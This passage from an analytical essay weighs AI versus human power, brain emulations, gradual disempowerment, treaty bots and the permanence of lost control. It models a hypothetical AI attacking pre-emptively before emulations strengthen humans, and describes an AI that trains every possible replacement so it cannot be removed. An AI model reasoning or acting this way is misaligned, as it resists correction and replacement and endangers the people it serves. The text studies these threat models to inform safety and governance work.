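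Peace is possible only in the last two rows, where emulations either keep up with AI's growth or slow it down. This is a problem for the power argument, because Salamon and others expect emulations to narrow the gap only for a time. If AI then quickly left emulations behind, the second row would apply. Emulations would do more for peace if they remained useful defenders, or if people used the extra time to make AI's later growth gradual.

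Introducing emulations suddenly could also provoke AI to attack. Suppose AI already has a 60% chance of winning and learns that a new emulation project will soon raise humans' chance from 40% to 70%. AI can expect 5.0 units if it fights now but at most 4.6 if it waits, because humans will be strong enough to insist on 60% of everything from the next period onwards. It therefore has a reason to attack before the emulations are ready. If the project would raise humans' chance only to 60%, AI could get up to 5.5 by waiting and would have no such reason. People who wanted emulations for protection might therefore be safer introducing them gradually, although this would be less useful if AI was improving fast.

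Biological people would face the same problem with emulations whose loyalty they doubted. If the emulations' chance of defeating biological people were about to rise from 10% to 60%, stopping the project by force would be worth 8.0 units to biological people, while waiting would be worth at most 5.5. A government might reasonably ban emulations for that reason, and emulations already running might resist the ban.

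Emulations might also be more willing to go to war, because they could replace their losses from backups, as Shulman's superorganisms would. If emulations led the human side, they could accept a war that did them little lasting harm but was disastrous for the people they were defending.

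## Whether aims and institutions matter more than the size of the gap

Whether emulations would accept a war that was disastrous for biological people depends on how much they care about those people, as well as on how strong they are. The same is true of AI. In the long run, relative power might matter less than what the stronger party wants and whether institutions or its own needs give it a reason to treat the weaker party well.

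### Four combinations of power and aims

The table gives illustrative scores for how well humans fare in four cases, from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best future AI could help bring about). "Hostile" covers indifferent AIs too, because an AI that wanted farmland for data centres could be as deadly as one that hated people.

| | Friendly AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 95 | 0 |
| Small gap | 80 | 30 |

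When the gap is small, friendly AI scores lower because a weaker AI would cure fewer diseases, and hostile AI scores higher because humans could defend part of what they have. On these numbers, making a hostile AI friendly improves the outcome by 50 points if the gap is small and 95 if it is large. Narrowing the gap improves the outcome by 30 points if AI is hostile but worsens it by 15 if AI is friendly. If *q* is the chance that AI is friendly, the average score is 95*q* with a large gap and 80*q* + 30(1 − *q*) with a small one, so the large gap is better when *q* exceeds two-thirds.

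This assumes that the gap is small because AI is weaker. If it is small because the human side is stronger, a friendly AI can still cure as many diseases, and the 80 rises to 95. The small gap is then better unless AI is certain to be friendly. Loyal emulations would therefore have an advantage over limits on AI, because they could protect people without giving up the benefits of a powerful AI.

### What has protected weaker parties

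Few power gaps between humans are wider than the one between newborns and their parents, yet most newborns do well. Their main protection is their parents' affection, which evolution favoured because neglectful parents left fewer descendants. But affection has often not been enough, and parents in many past societies abandoned or killed infants they couldn't feed or didn't want. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to children in 1889, 67 years after its first law against cruelty to cattle. Such laws work because the state is stronger than any parent, but there might be nobody strong enough to protect people mistreated by AI. Parents' advantage is also temporary, because children grow up.

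Animals show what happens when a much stronger party needs a weaker one without caring much about it. People need chickens, and more than 20 billion are alive at any time, but most of those raised for meat live in crowded sheds and die within weeks. When cars and tractors made horses much less useful, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The country has several million horses again, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. Affection partly made up for the lost need, but the horses had no say in either change.

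Small states often survive beside much larger ones. A treaty of 1867 guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality, but Germany occupied the country in both world wars. Luxembourg regained its independence because other states defeated Germany, and it has since relied on alliances and trade. No state rescued the Baltic states when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, and they became independent again only in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In both cases, the treaties and borders meant to protect small states held only when a strong enough state was willing to enforce them.

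Some colonial encounters began with a much smaller gap. Around the North American Great Lakes, the French and British long needed Indigenous nations as fur traders and as allies against each other, so they gave presents and respected many local customs. After the War of 1812, Britain and the United States had far less need of these alliances, while settlers increasingly wanted the nations' land. In the following decades, the United States forced many of these nations west. They lost influence as others stopped needing them, though the growing number of settlers must account for part of the loss.

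Māori chiefs in New Zealand signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, when Māori greatly outnumbered settlers. By the late 1850s the two populations were about equal. War followed, the colonial government confiscated over a million hectares, and in 1877 a judge dismissed the treaty as a "simple nullity". The treaty couldn't protect Māori once the balance of power had shifted, but it gave their descendants a basis for claims when public opinion later changed. Parliament set up a tribunal in 1975 to hear those claims, and governments have since returned some land and paid compensation, though only for a small fraction of the losses.

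### The case for power

The best reason to think power matters more than aims is that affection protected infants and horses only as long as it lasted, and neither could do anything if it failed. People might misjudge an AI's aims if it behaved well only because developers were still testing it. Its aims might also change through retraining, or it might build a successor that didn't share them. Competition could also replace generous AI systems with selfish ones, as in the earlier example of emulations whose spending on humans shrank their share of the population.

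Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose a friendly AI has a 1% chance each year of turning against human interests. If people can do nothing about it, the AI has only a 37% chance of staying friendly for a century. If they can detect and reverse nine out of ten such changes, the chance of a century without an uncorrected change is about 90%.

Such risks add up sooner if digital societies change faster than human ones, as Caplan's calculation about ems seizing property showed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if wars, revolutions and confiscations came as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. At a thousand times human speed, one upheaval every 50 subjective years would mean one every 18 calendar days.

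To correct AI's mistakes, people need to be able to notice when it is no longer serving them and to replace it, but they don't need to match its power. A patient can dismiss a surgeon without knowing how to operate, if another surgeon is available and the first can't stop her from leaving. Emulations that raised the human side's total power but could neither notice when AI stopped serving people nor replace it would add much less to people's safety than one would expect from their number.

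### The case for aims

People could be better off with a friendly AI more powerful than they are than with a hostile AI of equal power. In the simple conflict model described earlier, two equal sides waste half their resources fighting. A friendly AI would have no reason to fight people, and could give them medicine and wealth that they could never produce themselves.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that shared their goals might govern better. The notes compare a human who insists on making big decisions to a ten-year-old who does the same.

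Even weak goodwill from an AI might be enough for people to live well. In Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, described earlier, humans get only 0.01% of all resources and may still be almost as well off as if they had everything. An AI that held the rest would give up very little by keeping people comfortable. But if people occupied land that it wanted for something else, it would have to care about them enough to leave them there.

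It also matters whom the AI is friendly to. An AI that cared equally about all minds might favour digital minds over biological people, because digital minds would need far fewer resources. Emulations with ordinary human values might reach the same conclusion, much as taxpayers who gladly pay for strangers' medical care would probably object if it cost a trillion dollars per patient.

Good aims could also give people power, because a well-meaning AI that knew it might be wrong about what people wanted would have a reason to let them correct it. Power can't make a hostile AI care about people, although it might give people time to replace it with one that does. This makes aims more important if AI will eventually be far stronger than the human side whatever people do. Power would then be most useful before that happens, while people can still find out what an AI's aims are and change them.

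### How people could lose influence without a fight

Both arguments depend on the assumption that some party holds power and has aims. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humans could lose influence even if no AI set out to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't work without them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to keep them going. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, much of the pressure on institutions to serve people disappears.

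A government that raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI takes over most jobs, the government might instead get nearly all its revenue from a few companies that run data centres. When those companies want a river to cool their machines and a town wants it for drinking water, the government can afford to lose the town's taxes but not the companies'. If AI also does the work of police officers and clerks, the government no longer needs the townspeople's cooperation either.

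Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that led people to starve or stop working have tended to die out with the groups that held them. If AI does the work and produces most books, films and conversation, harmful ideas could spread without weakening the economy that supports them.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a conference version of the paper, explains why people might not stop this. Decision-makers who keep humans involved eventually lose out to those who don't, and pressures in one system spread to the others. For example, citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs after the state has come to depend on the companies that replaced human workers.

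Oil states offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state living off AI revenue to states that live off oil, and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. The comparison is more convincing for citizens' influence than for their living standards, since people in Saudi Arabia and Oman have fairly high average incomes but little say in government. Norway has remained a strong democracy despite its oil wealth, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found the oil. This supports acting early and suggests that established institutions can survive when a state no longer needs its citizens' work.

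A related change could begin with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, points out that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily harmful, but that it disempowers people if it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams of AI and people disempowered in this way were more productive than people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even with humans still taking part.

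### How critics and supporters have replied

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence in this way, but doubts that everyone would. If AI can't own property, its earnings go to human owners, who also decide which culture to pay for, even if AI produces it. The people who run leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, then agree among themselves to prevent it. On this view, any convincing story of gradual disempowerment either involves AI that doesn't reliably pursue its users' goals or ends with a small group of people in power. The paper guesses that all humans losing power to reliable AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

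Much depends on how much keeping humans in charge slows growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one lets AI make every decision while the other waits for human approval. If waiting reduces annual growth from 12% to 10%, the first company is about twice as large as the second after 40 years. If AI could grow the first company by 20% a year, it would be more than 30 times as large as the second. The critic replies that owners could let AI run the company and keep only the right to change its goals, which would slow growth very little. But an owner who rarely checked what the AI was doing might not know when to use that right.

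Leaders may also have less freedom than the critic assumes. Shareholders might dismiss a chief executive who slows growth to keep humans in charge, and a president who does the same might lose an election or an arms race. Each may feel powerful while doing what keeps the company or state competitive.

The same notes describe a scenario in which everyone loses influence. About 20 companies in several countries compete to sell AI that doesn't seek power but sometimes pursues worthless goals of its own. Using it is profitable, so people adopt beliefs that justify using it, such as that AI has a right to its preferences or that nobody should care what happens in 20 years. They also prefer AI that doesn't warn them. More cautious people start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected, but thought such unreliable AI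 might not last, because people could assign millions of fast AI researchers to fix it.

Critics and supporters also disagree about whether people could respond in time. The notes argue that a gradual problem is easier to understand and fix as it develops. Arbel and colleagues point out that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans would be unlikely to survive the process for long, and that he knows of no good solution.

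Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the problem. He expects people to resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811–12 and farm labourers did when they smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Some opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 to demand rules on its use. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's welfare systems might absorb job losses better than the United States could, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. His "social singularity" is a sudden social break caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and it could come before the AI itself.

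Jedlička is right that a decline would probably meet serious opposition. But his historical examples had mostly short-lived effects, as he accepts. A strike also works only against an employer who needs the strikers, as Hollywood studios still needed writers in 2023, so resistance is likely to be most effective before AI can replace the people resisting. Differences between countries may last longer, because a country that kept its people in charge and could still defend itself could show others that this was possible.

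### Whether emulations would restore the need for people

Emulations could make human minds necessary to the economy again, and perhaps to governments as officials and soldiers, but the biological people they came from would have no essential labour to withhold. If emulations arrived before AI could do most jobs, they would end the need for biological labour sooner than AI would have. If they arrived afterwards, at anything like the 2026 memo's prices, hardly anyone would hire them for ordinary work.

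Even emulations might have little bargaining power, because a government facing a strike could replace the strikers with copies of whoever was most willing to work. Elections wouldn't make up for this unless societies limited the copying of voters.

Emulations would restore some limits on culture, since ideas that drove emulated workers to despair would damage an economy that depended on their work. But a belief that farming wastes land could harm biological people without harming emulations, which wouldn't need food. Emulations would protect biological people from such ideas only if they cared about those people.

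Emulations might make civilisation less varied. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. According to the paper, humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. Emulations copied from a few people would tend to fail together.

Emulations would do most to restore the need for people in jobs that require a trusted human mind, such as checking AI systems on behalf of voters. Governments would then need those emulations, and laws could require the emulations to answer to biological citizens. But that requirement would be a political choice and would last only as long as someone could enforce it.

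### How an early advantage could become permanent

Fast growth could turn a small lead into lasting dominance. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a society that could use resources in space to grow far larger than those that stayed on Earth. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one doubles its economy every year while the other takes two years. The first economy is 32 times as large as the second after 10 years and over a thousand times as large after 20. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to outgrow rivals may be more likely than an immediate attack, in which the attacker would lose a lot. But once the leader was overwhelmingly strong, it could coerce others with little loss to itself.

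A leader could then make its rule very hard to overturn, since a digital ruler need not age and its guards could all be copies of one loyal mind. Digital minds could also hold rivals to their promises. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement, constitution or law.

Treaty bots might solve the commitment problem described earlier, in which AI can't bind itself to keep a deal once it grows stronger. But it would be hard to build one that both sides could trust. If they built it together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't detect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled side can't design a capable enough one. Emulated engineers could help humans, since they would have more time to study and test a design.

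An advantage could also last because nobody wants to reverse it. A government could teach or alter minds to be loyal to it, and those minds would then oppose changing back. Other early choices last because changing them is expensive. Jedlička gives the example of British railways, where an 1846 law settled a dispute over track width. Once companies had built lines, trains and stations to fit, later generations had little reason to start again. Early decisions about how AI systems work and who controls them might last for similar reasons.

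An early advantage could still be lost. A rival might catch up before the leader became dominant, or a security flaw shared by every copied guard might suddenly bring down a regime and perhaps give power to someone worse. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, and suggest that digital minds could keep saved earlier versions of themselves, which would have to approve later changes to their motives. If a government altered an emulation's loyalties, the version saved beforehand could reject the change, unless the government controlled the saved file.

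### What a claim of permanence has to establish

A long-lasting advantage isn't necessarily permanent. The Baltic states waited half a century to regain independence, and someone writing in 1980 might reasonably have thought it was lost for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently losing any realistic way to restore it. The paper argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish either catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power would cause harm and why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

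Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have from how likely they are to keep it or get it back. Suppose AI makes 99% of a country's important decisions, but citizens can vote each year to replace it, independent engineers can make the switch, and other AI systems are ready to take over. Those citizens still have control. Now suppose people in another country make half the important decisions, but nobody remembers how to run the power grid without AI, and the AI in charge trains every possible replacement. People in the second country have more influence today but less chance of recovering it if something goes wrong.

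Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. Their standard of proof is reasonable for predicting that people will permanently lose control, but it would be dangerous for deciding when to act. Failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, so by the time anyone could be sure, it would be too late to prevent the loss. A government might therefore want to protect the means of recovery, such as independent engineers and alternative AI systems, well before it knows whether it will need them.

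Emulations could help preserve those means if they kept the skills needed to run essential services without AI and remained answerable to the public. A small group might be enough, even if it hardly changed the overall balance of power. But a much larger population could make recovery harder if it replaced the last people who had those skills and then refused to give up control.
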